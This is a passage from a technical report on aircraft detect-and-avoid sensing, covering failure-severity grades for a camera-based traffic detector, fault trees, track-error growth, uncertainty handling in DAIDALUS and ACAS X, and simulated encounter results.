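| Pilot, no threat | Minor | Major | The crew search the sky before traffic arrives | 100 times |
| Pilot, threat | Minor | Hazardous | The crew stop reading an empty display as an empty sky | 10,000 times |
| Computer, no threat | Minor | Hazardous | The aircraft has time to slow down, divert or land | 10,000 times |
| Computer, threat | Hazardous | Catastrophic | Another system has a chance to find the threat | 100 times |

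Suppose the detector on a pilotless aircraft stops working once in 10,000 flight hours. With no threat nearby, the limit is one loss in 1,000 flight hours if the loss is announced and one in 10 million if it is unannounced. The detector meets the first limit, but the monitor would have to announce at least 99.9% of the failures to meet the second. For a pilot's display, the unannounced limit is one in 100,000 flight hours, so announcing 90% would be enough.

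When a pilot uses the detector, wrong tracks have the same severity ratings as lost ones. Both are minor if the crew receive a warning. Without a warning, they are major if there is no threat and hazardous if there is one. When a computer uses the detector, Cima and colleagues rate misleading tracks as catastrophic whether or not there is a threat, because a false track could make the aircraft pitch down close to the ground. An undetected loss of tracks, by contrast, can lead to a collision only if another aircraft is there.

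The severity of a failure depends on how much authority the computer has. The FAA similarly classifies an unannounced autopilot malfunction as major if the autopilot has limited authority over one axis, and as catastrophic if its authority is unlimited.

Cima and colleagues rate wrong tracks in the computer as hazardous even when the system detects the error, because the aircraft is then one event away from a catastrophe. But the aircraft is also one event away from a catastrophe after an announced loss with no threat, which they rate as minor. A computer that discards wrong tracks is in the same position as one that receives none, so the two failures should probably have the same rating.

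FAA equipment standards also separate silent or misleading failures from simple loss. A draft of the FAA's *TSO-C195c*, for displays that use ADS-B to help pilots find traffic by eye, rates loss of the function as minor and hazardously misleading information as major. The draft of the FAA's *TSO-C212a* (2025), for airborne traffic radar, rates loss as minor and lists unannounced loss as a separate condition. The FAA signed the final radar standard on 24 February (FAA, 2026). TCAS standards were slower to make this distinction. According to the FAA's slide presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems*, TSO-C119e and earlier versions listed only loss of function, and the classifications merited review. The FAA also wants crews to learn of a TCAS failure "promptly and conspicuously".

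### Why an announced loss can still be hazardous

Suppose the glider is 31 seconds away when a pilotless aircraft's detector fails and announces the failure. The message marks the empty track list as unreliable but does not give the glider's position. If the detector had already reported the glider, the computer could extrapolate the last track for a few seconds. If the detector failed before the first detection, the computer has no data for choosing which way to turn. Slowing down may not take the aircraft out of the glider's path, and landing takes longer than 31 seconds. Cima and colleagues grade the failure as hazardous because other systems may not detect the threat in time, and they assume no help from air traffic control.

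When a pilot uses the detector, the analysis rates its announced loss as minor regardless of the threat. This seems too lenient if the failure warning comes 31 seconds before the glider arrives. The crew can look out of the window, but they must first notice the warning and then find a small aircraft without a symbol to show them where to look.

Announcing a failure reduces risk largely by shortening the time the aircraft flies without protection. Suppose an aircraft meets a threat once in 1,000 flight hours. If it lands within five minutes of an announced failure, the chance of meeting a threat in that time is about 1 in 12,000. If the failure stays hidden for ten flight hours, the chance is 1 in 100.

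Ground tests also matter because maintenance staff may find a failure that the monitor missed. If hidden failures occur once in 10 million hours and each lasts ten hours, a hidden failure coincides with a threat about once in a billion hours, which is the catastrophic limit. If each lasts a hundred hours, the two coincide at ten times that limit.

### Assumptions about crews and host aircraft

Cima and colleagues assume that crews watch for traffic as carefully with the detector as they would without it. If pilots relax instead, an unannounced failure leaves them with no detector and a weaker lookout, so the major grade could be too low even with no threat nearby. The gap between the announced and unannounced grades suggests some reliance on the detector, because a failure warning would change little if crews searched just as carefully with the detector running.

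The FAA rates total loss of a traffic display as minor in its examples, because pilots remain responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. But pilots can still keep a poor lookout, and low sun can dazzle both them and the cameras, so the crew and the detector can fail for the same reason. The FAA tells applicants to consider weather and other conditions that make it harder for a crew to cope. By that reasoning, a "degraded" status caused by low sun may deserve a more severe rating than a failed cable, which does not affect the pilot's view.

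The minor grade for announced loss also depends on an alert and a flight-manual procedure that Cima and colleagues assume someone will develop. The procedure has to give the crew something useful to do, such as sharing out the lookout, asking a controller for traffic information or leaving a busy area, because an alert alone would not justify the grade.

For a pilotless aircraft, Cima and colleagues assume that the host takes appropriate action once it learns of the failure. The FAA's *Detect and Avoid Equipment and Systems* (2025), a form for drone operators, includes a question about what an automated system does when it fails, with returning home, holding position and landing at once as examples. A drone 10 kilometres from home, flying at 20 metres a second, would take more than eight minutes to return without traffic detection. A drone that holds position may be in another aircraft's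 path, and one that lands at once may come down on a road. The detector's manufacturer cannot justify the minor grade alone, because the grade depends on the aircraft's response and the route.

### Inhibition below 300 feet

The detector deliberately suppresses its output below 300 feet. If the suppression fails to start, false alerts may distract the crew during take-off or landing. Cima and colleagues rate this failure as major for a pilot's display, because it adds work at a critical time. They list no equivalent failure for a flight computer, but they call a false track near the ground catastrophic.

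If the suppression does not end, the detector remains inhibited above 300 feet. Cima and colleagues treat this as an unannounced total loss, so its severity is major when no threat is present and hazardous when there is one.

The status message can expose this second fault. Suppose the height input sticks at 200 feet while the aircraft climbs to 3,000 feet. An empty track list looks normal, but a status of "inhibited" is plainly wrong at that height. A pilot could notice this, and a computer could compare the status with a second source of height.

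### Fault trees for drone surveillance

Engineers grade consequences in a hazard assessment and use a *fault tree* to estimate how often they occur. They start the tree with one bad outcome and trace it back to the component failures that could cause it. If the outcome needs several independent failures together, they multiply the probabilities of those failures. If any one failure is enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate when they are small.

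If the detector fails once in 10,000 hours and its monitor misses 1 failure in 1,000, unannounced loss occurs once in 10 million hours. Multiplying these rates is valid only if the two failures are independent. If the detector and monitor share a processor that freezes once in 100,000 hours with the status stuck at "working", unannounced loss is about a hundred times more frequent.

*UAS Surveillance Criticality* (Allen, Arnold and colleagues, 2016) presents fault trees for larger drones. The work was project A6 of ASSURE, a group of universities that does drone research for the FAA. The outcome at the top of the trees is that two aircraft meet when the avoidance equipment on both has failed. The drone has TCAS, ADS-B and radar, and the other aircraft has TCAS, ADS-B and a pilot's eyes. Allen and colleagues took the failure rates from minimum equipment standards, not from records of equipment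 in service.

The calculated probability that all this protection fails ranged from about 1 in 85 trillion to 1 in 78 billion, depending on which equipment was working. Working ADS-B on the other aircraft reduced the probability by a factor of almost 500, but adding TCAS to both aircraft more than doubled it. Allen and colleagues attribute the increase to a more complex system having more ways to fail. This could explain more misleading output, but not more frequent loss of all protection, since fitting TCAS does not disable the radar. The totals do not separate misleading output from loss of protection.

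These tiny probabilities deserve little trust because they come from multiplying several assumed rates, and the trees and hazard tables do not always use the same ones. The TCAS failure rate, for example, is 1 in 100,000 in the trees and 1 in 10 million in the tables. The team also examined a week of ADS-B data from 642 aircraft near Grand Forks, North Dakota, and counted gaps equal to 6.6% of the 534,736 data points. Most gaps lasted less than five seconds, and some of the longest probably occurred because aircraft flew out of range, so 6.6% is not an equipment failure rate. But an avoidance system must also handle these gaps, and the assumed ADS-B failure rate of 1 in 100,000 does not account for them.

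The hazard tables are more useful. They grade each failure by airspace class. Classes run from A, the most controlled, to G, the least. The study assumes that controllers do not separate aircraft in class E below 10,000 feet.

| Failure on the drone | Assumed rate in the tables | Class D, with a control tower | Class E below 10,000 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transponder stops | 1 in 1,000 | Major | Hazardous |
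| Transponder sends wrong data | 1 in 100,000 | Major | Hazardous |
| TCAS stops | 1 in 10 million | Minor | Minor |
| Radar stops; other aircraft has a transponder | 1 in 1,000 | Minor | Minor |
| Radar stops; other aircraft has none | 1 in 1,000 | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

The transponder scores badly because both TCAS and ADS-B depend on it. The last row matters most for the glider. Once the radar has stopped, the glider pilot's lookout is the only protection left in class E, and Allen and colleagues estimate that it also fails in about 1 in 10 encounters. A camera would matter as much if it were the only sensor able to detect the glider.

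Allen and colleagues distinguish equipment that stops working from equipment that sends wrong data, but they do not distinguish announced failures from unannounced ones. A radar that reports its own failure therefore gets the same grade as one that fails silently. The study also has no case of a radar producing false tracks. It can show which sensors most need health reporting, but not how much the reporting helps. The study lowers the last grade in class D because controllers can help. However, the FAA advises that air traffic control is usually not a mitigating factor for small aeroplanes, and Cima and colleagues are similarly cautious.

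### The cost of false warnings and complex monitors

A monitor that announces almost every failure will sometimes announce one that has not happened. A false warning adds to a crew's workload and makes them ignore a display that is correct. It makes a pilotless aircraft divert or land unnecessarily. Cima and colleagues do not grade false failure warnings separately and leave spurious alerts to the existing rules on crew alerting. A grade of Minor seems reasonable, because the aircraft responds as it would to a real announced loss. The Class IV limit would then be one false warning in 1,000 hours.

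Even one false warning per 1,000 hours could undermine the system. If the detector fails once in 10,000 hours, crews would receive ten false warnings for every true one and might learn to ignore them all. The false-warning rate is also hard to achieve, because a monitor that checks once a second makes 3.6 million checks in 1,000 hours, and only one of them may produce a false warning. The designer could require three bad checks in a row, which removes most momentary errors, but the glider comes another 130 metres closer between the first check and the third.

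For a flight computer with no threat nearby, the Class IV limits would allow 10,000 false warnings for every hidden failure. No operator would keep a monitor with that ratio switched on. The limits show that a designer should prefer false warnings to hidden failures, but the acceptable ratio depends on how people and aircraft respond to repeated false warnings.

A good monitor cannot make up for a poor detector because, as Cima and colleagues point out, even a perfect monitor shows only that the detector has failed and does not find traffic. They argue that if the monitor has to be very complex, engineers can probably build a more reliable system by putting that effort into the detector. Switching to a backup can also introduce new faults. Cima and colleagues recommend a high assurance level for the neural network, tracker and input monitor together, even though the aircraft has a separate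 safety monitor.

### Judgement and missing cases

The grades are expert judgements. The applicant proposes them, the certification authority agrees or objects, and the FAA calls for "significant engineering judgment and common sense" in making them. Two competent teams could disagree about whether a silent failure is major or hazardous for a pilot's display, and in Class IV their disagreement would change the permitted failure rate a hundredfold. The table of grades is not evidence that crews stay alert, though experiments can test whether they do.

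The public version of Cima and colleagues' report also omits the fault trees and the assurance levels for individual components, for confidentiality. It gives the severity of an unannounced failure but not its expected frequency, so outside readers cannot check whether the detector would meet the limits.

The table also has no separate row for a healthy detector that misses one aircraft, such as the helicopter that occupies a single pixel. The FAA includes normal responses to unusual external conditions in a hazard assessment, so the assessment should cover this case. If a pilotless aircraft is on a collision course with that helicopter, the missed detection has the same result as an unannounced loss with a threat present, which Cima and colleagues rate as catastrophic.

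## The mathematics of extrapolated tracks and uncertain avoidance decisions

When a detector loses the glider for a few seconds, the tracker keeps reporting a position for it. The error in that position grows every second, at a rate a designer can calculate. That rate determines what a report must contain and how much margin the avoidance logic should add.

### From first detection to deletion

Cima and colleagues describe the tracker as a state machine, with fixed rules for creating, confirming, extrapolating and deleting tracks. It matches each new detection to an existing track or, if none fits, starts a new one. It extrapolates tracks when the network misses an aircraft or runs more slowly than the output, and it deletes tentative tracks that it never confirms.

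The confirmation rule has to balance speed against false alarms. Suppose the tracker requires three detections in five frames, and the network detects a visible glider in 80% of frames. The tracker then confirms the glider within five frames 94% of the time. A false alarm that appears in the same place in 1% of frames has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being confirmed.

Both figures depend on the assumption that errors in different frames are independent. Cima and colleagues mention that a network consistently detected traffic cones as helicopters. If it does so in 80% of frames, a cone passes the test as easily as the glider.

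Choosing when to delete a track involves a similar tradeoff. If the tracker deletes a track after five misses in a row, a departed aircraft stays on the list for five frames. A visible glider has only a 1 in 3,125 chance of five independent misses in a given run of five frames, but a patch of haze could easily cause five misses in a row. The tracker would then drop the glider and later report it as a new track with no history.

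Association becomes less reliable as a track ages because the tracker searches a wider area. For example, suppose the standard deviations are 30 metres for a track's position, 2 metres a second for its velocity, and 30 metres for the position of a new detection. A tracker that accepts detections within three standard deviations searches a radius of 127 metres after one second and 220 metres after thirty. After thirty seconds, it could therefore assign a second glider 200 metres from the predicted position to the older track. Jamoom (2016), in *Unmanned Aircraft System Sense and Avoid Integrity and Continuity*, counts such mistakes as a separate source of risk because one wrong association can cause large errors in the estimated path.

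### How errors grow without new detections

To extrapolate, the tracker multiplies the estimated velocity by the elapsed time *t* and adds the result to the last position. If that position was wrong by *e*<sub>p</sub> and the velocity by *e*<sub>v</sub>, the new position is wrong by *e*<sub>p</sub> + *t e*<sub>v</sub>. An unknown constant acceleration *a* adds ½*at*². The variance of the total error, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

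$$\sigma^2(t) = \sigma_p^2 + 2t\,c_{pv} + t^2\sigma_v^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}t^4\sigma_a^2$$

where σ<sub>p</sub>, σ<sub>v</sub> and σ<sub>a</sub> are the standard deviations of the position error, the velocity error and the unknown acceleration, and *c*<sub>pv</sub> is the covariance of the position and velocity errors. The formula assumes that the acceleration stays constant during the gap and has no connection with the other errors.

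With errors of 30 metres and 2 metres a second, no covariance and no manoeuvre, the standard deviation is √(30² + 20²) = 36 metres after 10 seconds and √(30² + 60²) = 67 metres after 30. An acceleration of 1 metre per second squared moves the glider a further 50 metres in 10 seconds and 450 metres in 30. A glider reaches that acceleration in a turn with only about 6 degrees of bank. (The direction of the acceleration changes during the turn, so at 25 metres a second the 30-second figure is nearer 430 metres.)

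| Time since last detection | Standard deviation without manoeuvres | Displacement from 1 m/s² | Standard deviation if σ<sub>a</sub> is 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m | 0 m | 30 m |
| 5 s | 32 m | 13 m | 34 m |
| 10 s | 36 m | 50 m | 62 m |
| 20 s | 50 m | 200 m | 206 m |
| 30 s | 67 m | 450 m | 455 m |

The manoeuvre term adds little to the uncertainty in the first five seconds but accounts for nearly all of it by 20 seconds. After 30 seconds, a tracker that left the term out would report a standard deviation of 67 metres, although the glider could be almost seven times that distance from its reported position.

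The covariance between position and velocity errors also matters, because trackers often estimate velocity from successive positions. If the last position is too far right, the velocity probably points too far right as well. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, the 30-second figure without manoeuvres rises from 67 to 79 metres. Separate ± figures for position and velocity leave out the correlation, so they would not show this increase.

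### Why a report needs a flag, an age and an uncertainty

An uncertainty of 67 metres could describe a poor measurement from this second or a good one from 30 seconds ago. Only the new measurement would reflect a turn the glider made in those 30 seconds. If the report also gives the measurement's age, the avoidance logic can make its own allowance for manoeuvres since then, perhaps a larger one for a small drone than for an airliner.

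The age of the last measurement is not enough either, because it does not show how accurate that measurement was. After 30 seconds, a velocity error of 2 metres a second contributes 60 metres of position error, and a velocity error of 10 metres a second contributes 300 metres.

The "measured or extrapolated" flag is useful even alongside an exact age because it distinguishes two kinds of delay. A measured track can be two seconds old because the image took that long to process, while an extrapolated track can be equally old because the network examined newer images and did not find the glider. Failing to find the glider should reduce the user's trust in the track more than a processing delay, since the glider may have turned or the track may have been false from the start.

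The receiving software must also account for the age of the data. According to NASA's manual for the second version of DAIDALUS, the software does not filter tracks or store earlier aircraft positions. If a slow sensor has sent no new data, the host program can resubmit the last state with its original time, and DAIDALUS projects the position forward in a straight line. The manual describes no matching increase in uncertainty, so the host should increase the standard deviations itself.

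The manual's sample code for this case uses a newer time stamp from another aircraft, apparently by mistake. If a programmer copied the code, and the glider was flying at 25 metres a second with data three seconds older than the stamp, DAIDALUS would misplace it by 75 metres. The reported uncertainty would not include that error.

### Converting angle errors to distances

Cameras and radars measure direction as an angle, so a fixed angular error becomes a larger position error at longer range. A one-degree error at 4 nautical miles (7,408 metres) is 7,408 × tan 1° = 129 metres, or 424 feet. An elevation error of that size nearly equals the 450-foot vertical limit for well clear. An aircraft 800 feet above could appear to be 376 feet above and cause a false alert, and one 400 feet above could appear to be 824 feet above and cause no alert.

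Jamoom gives typical accuracies for several sensors, which convert to these sideways errors:

| Sensor | Angle error | At 1 nautical mile | At 4 nautical miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS bearing | 9–15° | 293–496 m | 1,173–1,985 m |
| Airborne radar | 0.5–2° | 16–65 m | 65–259 m |
| Camera | 0.1–0.5° | 3–16 m | 13–65 m |

These errors also affect the estimated velocity. If a tracker measures direction twice, ten seconds apart, and each position has a sideways error of 129 metres, the sideways speed has an error of about 18 metres a second. Over the next minute, that adds about 1,090 metres of position error, close to the 4,000-foot (1,219-metre) horizontal limit. More readings in between would reduce the error, but the tracker needs time to collect them.

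Theunissen (2024) explains in *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation for Detect and Avoid Systems* that velocity error limits how far ahead the avoidance logic can usefully predict. For radar and for older transponders that send altitude but no position, Theunissen expects velocity error to be the main cause of missed and incorrect alerts.

The problem is worse when aircraft converge slowly, because the error grows over a longer time. At a distance of 2,000 metres and a closing speed of 65 metres a second, a sideways velocity error of 2 metres a second grows for 31 seconds and shifts the predicted miss distance by 62 metres. At a closing speed of 10 metres a second, it grows for 200 seconds and the shift is 400 metres.

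### What a filter assumes about errors

Trackers usually combine extrapolated positions with new detections in a *Kalman filter*, which gives more weight to whichever has the smaller variance. In one dimension, the weight on the new detection is

$$K = \frac{P}{P + R}$$

where *P* is the variance of the extrapolated position and *R* the variance of the detection. After the 30-second gap without manoeuvres, *P* is 67², or about 4,500, and *R* is 30², or 900. The filter therefore gives the new detection 83% of the weight and reports a combined standard deviation of 27 metres.

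That figure is right only if the assumptions listed by Cima and colleagues hold: the errors average zero, their covariances are known, and the error in one frame is uncorrelated with those in other frames, with the starting estimate and with the aircraft's random movements. The errors do not have to be normally distributed. If they are not, the Kalman filter is still the best linear method, though a non-linear method might do better.

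A neural network can break these assumptions even if it performs very well on average. The assurance method that Cima and colleagues propose limits the average size of the network's errors over all intended conditions, but doesn't show that the errors cancel out or that the network performs well in each condition. The network could place distant gliders slightly too far away in haze and still pass, because most of the test images were clear.

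Suppose the detector's distance errors have a standard deviation of 150 metres and the filter averages ten frames. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average is 150/√10 = 47 metres. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, the general formula gives

$$\sigma_{\text{mean}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}} = 150\sqrt{\frac{1 + 9 \times 0.9}{10}} = 143\ \text{metres}$$

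where *n* is the number of frames and *ρ* the correlation. Averaging has barely improved the measurement, but a filter that assumes independence still reports 47 metres. A larger number of frames would make matters worse, because the reported uncertainty would keep shrinking while the real one stayed almost the same.

Cima and colleagues suggest treating successive images as repeated measurements of the same quantity, so that engineers could estimate uncertainty from the spread between frames. This estimate includes random error but doesn't include error that all the frames share. To measure the shared error, engineers would have to compare the detector's output with an independent record of the aircraft's actual position.

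Conventional sensors have lasting errors too. Theunissen notes that in the test data supplied with DO-365B, a later edition of the detect-and-avoid standard, ADS-B errors take five minutes to lose their correlation, so they hardly change during a 31-second encounter. For the older transponders, each test run has a fixed distance error as well as random noise. Engineers who know the size and duration of such errors can allow for them, for example by having the filter estimate a constant offset.

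Engineers using a neural network first have to find the conditions that cause its errors. Cima and colleagues recommend correcting the training data where possible, and otherwise identifying the difficult conditions and handling them separately. Engineers can then test whether the remaining errors average zero. They must also check whether the network's confidence estimates are calibrated before a filter uses them.

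### Error bounds in DAIDALUS

DAIDALUS builds its error ellipses from two covariance matrices for each aircraft, one for horizontal position and one for horizontal velocity. The *eigenvalues* of each matrix are the variances along the long and short axes of the ellipse. DAIDALUS takes the square root of the larger eigenvalue to get the standard deviation along the long axis, multiplies it by a chosen number, and adds the results for the two aircraft. It bounds the errors in height and vertical speed separately.

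This procedure discards the ellipse's shape. The glider's covariance would justify the earlier margins of 459 metres along the line of sight and 69 metres across it, but the published formula applies 459 metres in every direction. Adding the two aircraft's bounds is also cautious, because two bounds of 100 metres add up to 200 metres, while independent errors would combine to about 141 metres.

Narkawicz and colleagues proved that if the true errors are within the bounds and both aircraft fly straight, the algorithm reports every real loss of well clear in the period it checks. The theorem does not cover false alerts or how often the errors stay within the bounds.

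The share of horizontal errors that the ellipse covers depends on the multipliers applied to the standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the own aircraft's errors are negligible, a multiplier of 2 covers between 86% and 95% of them, depending on the ellipse's shape. Coverage can fall below the usual 95% because that figure is for errors in one dimension, and horizontal position has two.

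For horizontal velocity, the multiplier changes with distance:

$$z(r) = \left(1 - \frac{r}{d}\right)z_{\text{near}} + \frac{r}{d}\,z_{\text{far}} \quad (r \le d), \qquad z(r) = z_{\text{far}} \quad (r > d)$$

If the multiplier is, for example, 2.0 at zero range and 0.4 at 3 miles, it is 1.2 at 1.5 miles. The misprinted version noted earlier would give an impossible −1.2 at 6 miles.

The small multiplier reduces false alerts at long range but weakens the guarantee there. A multiplier of 0.4 covers only 8% to 31% of velocity errors, so beyond 3 miles the theorem's conditions usually do not hold. This is a reasonable compromise, because the aircraft will come closer before anyone has to manoeuvre. However, a developer could not use the theorem to claim that the system misses no distant threat. *Applying Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation Schemes to Detect-and-Avoid Systems* compares such settings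 with fixed safety margins in simulation.

Sometimes, within the possible errors, the same track could be either a clear hazard or a clearly safe pass. Theunissen concludes that the uncertainty is then too large for a reliable alert. The logic can wait for better data if the standard still allows time, or require several positive results before it alerts. It can't do either for long, because the standard requires an alert within five seconds if another aircraft suddenly manoeuvres into the hazard zone.

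Narkawicz and colleagues also developed a second method, which alerts when the probability of losing well clear may exceed a set threshold. It uses *Cantelli's inequality*, which limits how often any quantity with a known mean and variance can be far above its mean. For a probability *p*, the required number of standard deviations is √(1/*p* − 1). At 5% this gives 4.4, compared with 1.6 for a normal distribution, because the inequality doesn't assume a particular distribution. This method also assumes straight flight, and it treats the horizontal velocity error as a fixed multiple of the position error, which simplifies how the two vary together.

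The proofs cover mathematical versions of the algorithms, which programmers translated into code by hand. Narkawicz and colleagues planned to run both versions on the same test cases and compare the outputs. This would catch many translation mistakes but would not extend the proofs to the code.

### Weighted possibilities in ACAS X

DAIDALUS treats every state within its bounds as possible but does not weight them by likelihood. ACAS X works from a set of possible states weighted by likelihood, called a *belief state*. The samples in this set draw closer together as certainty increases (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013, *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*).

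The precalculated table in ACAS X gives the expected cost of each advisory in each state. Near-collisions have a high cost, and unnecessary or reversed advisories have a lower one. The software averages the costs over the belief state and selects the advisory with the lowest result. In this example the weights and costs are invented:

| Possible height of the other aircraft | Weight | Climb | Descend | No advisory |
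|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ft above | 0.3 | 95 | 5 | 15 |
| 50 ft above | 0.4 | 70 | 35 | 45 |
| 100 ft below | 0.3 | 15 | 90 | 30 |
| **Weighted average** | | **61** | **42.5** | **31.5** |

The other aircraft's average height is 50 feet above the pilot's own. A system that used only this average would read the middle row and choose to descend. ACAS X would give no advisory yet, because there is a 30% chance that the other aircraft is below. If the next measurement moved 0.2 of the weight from the bottom row to the middle one, the cost would be 31.5 for descending and 34.5 for no advisory, so ACAS X would advise a descent.

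TCAS uses a cruder rule. According to Katz and colleagues, it withholds a resolution advisory when the other aircraft's track is highly uncertain. This avoids a manoeuvre in the wrong direction but also withholds one that would help in nearly all the likely cases.

ACAS X handles future manoeuvres separately from sensor errors. When engineers calculate the table, they assume random accelerations by the other aircraft and random delays in the pilot's response. The table therefore allows for the manoeuvre term in the extrapolation formula, while the belief state covers errors in current position and velocity. DAIDALUS assumes that other aircraft fly straight, so it makes no allowance for their manoeuvres.

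The table is calculated as if ACAS X will have the exact state at every later step, so it doesn't account for the benefit of a manoeuvre that would improve the sensor's view. The chosen advisory is the best only under the assumed costs, movements and sensor errors. If a filter reports an uncertainty of 47 metres when the true figure is 143, the samples cluster too closely and ACAS X can issue an advisory when it should wait.

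### Integrity and continuity risk

Jamoom starts from the safety target and calculates how accurate a sensor must be to meet it. The method comes from aircraft landing systems and uses two probabilities. *Integrity risk* is the probability that the system senses no hazard when one exists. *Continuity risk* is the probability of an unplanned interruption, which for detect and avoid mainly means a false alert.

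Suppose the logic alerts when its estimate of the modified time to closest approach is 35 seconds or less. If the true value is exactly 35 seconds and the errors are symmetrical, the estimate will be too high half the time and the logic will miss the hazard. Jamoom therefore raises the alert threshold by *k* standard deviations. A further margin of *ℓ* standard deviations marks the point beyond which false alerts are acceptably rare:

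$$\text{alert threshold} = 35 + k\sigma, \qquad \text{protection level} = 35 + (k + \ell)\sigma$$

The logic also checks the horizontal miss distance and the predicted height difference, and an error in any of the three can hide a hazard. Jamoom adds the probabilities of these errors, which slightly overstates the total risk but avoids a difficult calculation. For a total integrity risk of 1 in a million, shared equally among the three, *k* is about 5. For a continuity risk of 1 in 1,000, *ℓ* is about 3.1.

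The glider's time to collision had a 95% interval of ±3 seconds, or a standard deviation of about 1.5. If the modified time had the same error, the logic would have to alert at about 43 seconds, and the protection level would be about 47. Margins of this size around every aircraft would waste airspace, so Jamoom limits the protection level to 10% above each original limit. The sensor and tracker must then achieve these standard deviations in time for the alert:

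| Quantity | Original limit | 10% margin | Largest standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified time | 35 s | 3.5 s | 0.43 s |
| Horizontal miss distance | 4,000 ft | 400 ft | 50 ft |
| Height difference | 450 ft | 45 ft | 5.6 ft |

The height requirement is very demanding. Even a perfect altimeter that reports in 25-foot steps has a rounding error with a standard deviation of about 7 feet. Jamoom's example sensor combines the best distance accuracy typical of radar with the best angle accuracy typical of cameras, giving an elevation error of 0.05 degrees. The sensor still needed adjustment for three-dimensional encounters, and Jamoom tested an elevation error of 0.01 degrees.

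The target may be stricter than necessary. Jamoom takes 1 in a million from the FAA's limits for major failures, which apply per flight hour, but uses it as the probability of missing a hazard that is already present. If an aircraft meets such a hazard once in 1,000 hours, the target allows one miss in a billion hours. The Class IV limit for a major failure is one in 100,000 hours, which at the same encounter rate would allow 1 in 100 hazards to be missed. The required *k* would then fall from about 5 to 2.7.

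The continuity guarantee is also narrower than it appears. If the true time is between 35 seconds and the raised alert threshold, the logic is more likely than not to give an unnecessary alert. Jamoom accepts this and limits false alerts only beyond the protection level. The formula averages the false-alert probabilities for the three quantities, which is valid if the probabilities are equal. If they differ, an aircraft that is safe in only one respect, such as height, could cause false alerts more often than the stated limit.

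Jamoom's proof assumes that a normal distribution with the stated variance does not understate the chance of large errors. It also uses a linear approximation to convert errors in position and velocity into errors in time and miss distance. The basic version assumes that relative velocity is constant and that the tracker assigns each detection to the correct aircraft. Later chapters allow for steady acceleration in a straight line and for wrongly assigned detections, but not for turns.

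The result depends most on the assumption about large errors. If an integrity risk of 1 in a million is divided equally among three quantities, each may exceed its margin about once in 3 million cases. The margin must then be 5 standard deviations if the errors are normally distributed, but more than 1,700 if it is set using Cantelli's inequality. To confirm the rate directly with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 9 million independent trials without a failure. Successive camera frames of the same glider would not be independent, because their errors are likely to repeat.

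## Simulated encounters with imperfect sensors

Engineers use simulated near-collisions to find out how much sensor error an avoidance system can tolerate, because flying millions of real ones is impossible. They run each encounter once without avoidance and once with the whole system working, then compare how often the aircraft come too close.

### How an encounter simulation works

Suppose a simulated encounter involves a drone and the glider. Engineers take the two flight paths from radar recordings or from a statistical model of real traffic. Every second, a sensor model adds errors to the glider's true position, and a tracker turns the results into a track with an estimated accuracy. The avoidance logic, usually DAIDALUS, checks the track and marks the unsafe headings. After a delay, a pilot model selects a heading and turns the drone. The glider stays on its original path.

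Wu and Lee, in *Impact of Airborne Radar Uncertainties on Detect-and-Avoid Systems’ Performance*, use a pilot model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory based on experiments with drone pilots. The modelled pilot takes 19 seconds to respond, the same time that Chen and colleagues allow, or 8 seconds after an urgent alert. This pilot never ignores an alert, even after a long run of false ones, so the simulations can be used to count false alerts but not to study how they affect a pilot's trust.

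The main safety measure is the *risk ratio*:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{near mid-air collision, with avoidance})}{P(\text{near mid-air collision, without avoidance})}$$

A ratio of 0.1 means the system removes 90% of the risk. A ratio above 1 means it causes more near-collisions than it prevents. The *loss of well clear ratio* applies the same calculation to the larger separation.

The *alert ratio* measures needless alerts, but its definition varies. Wu and Lee divide the number of encounters with an alert by the number that would lose well clear without avoidance. In *RTCA Detect and Avoid Phase 2*, Serres, Gill and colleagues (2022) divide the same number by the number that would become near mid-air collisions without avoidance. Suppose a system alerts in 300 of 1,000 encounters, and without avoidance 100 would lose well clear and 5 would become near mid-air collisions. The alert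 ratio is 3 by the first definition and 60 by the second.

Near mid-air collisions are so rare that estimating risk ratios requires very large samples. Serres and colleagues therefore simulate at least a million encounters for each scenario. In many runs, they include more close encounters than occur in real traffic, then give each one less weight to compensate.

### A fixed buffer against one computed from track accuracy

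Wu and Lee simulated more than 72,000 encounters between slow drones and light aircraft. They combined one day of projected drone flights, totaling 20,000 hours over 19 kinds of mission, with flight paths that US radars had recorded in 2012. The recorded aircraft had transponders, but Wu and Lee treated them as if they had none, because aircraft with and without transponders fly in much the same way. The drones could detect them only with airborne radar.

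The simulations used two levels of radar error. The smaller came from a radar in a flight test, with random errors of 10 metres in distance and 0.4 degrees in direction and elevation. The larger was the worst that the 2017 radar standard permits, with random errors of 21 metres and 1 degree, plus constant offsets of 15 metres and 0.5 degrees.

DAIDALUS allowed for these errors with either a fixed or a computed buffer. The fixed buffer multiplied the 2,200-foot well-clear radius by 1.52, giving about 3,340 feet for every track. The computed buffer used the tracker's reported accuracy, as in the second version of DAIDALUS, to allow for two standard deviations of horizontal position error.

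| Radar error | Buffer | Loss of well clear ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fixed | 7.3% |
| Smaller | Fixed | About 15% |
| Smaller | Computed | Just under 10% |
| Larger | Fixed | The highest of the five |
| Larger | Computed | 11.2% |

The smaller radar error doubled the loss-of-well-clear ratio, and the computed buffer reversed more than half of that increase. For near mid-air collisions, the error bars were so wide, even with 72,000 encounters, that Wu and Lee could conclude only that perfect data gave the lowest risk ratios.

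The computed buffer also had drawbacks. Radar error raised the alert ratio and the buffer raised it further, although moving from the smaller error to the larger added less than 5%. With perfect data, the drone made slightly more than four manoeuvres for each encounter that would otherwise have lost well clear. Radar error barely changed that number, but the computed buffer increased it by more than 20%.

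Real pilots tend to turn 35 degrees or more when the guidance shows that 30 degrees is enough. When Wu and Lee added a 5-degree margin to the modelled pilot's turns, the number of manoeuvres fell by 25% with perfect data and by about 10% with radar error and the computed buffer. A pilot who turns exactly 30 degrees is on the edge of the conflict range, where the next noisy measurement can trigger another alert. The margin did little to prevent losses of well clear.

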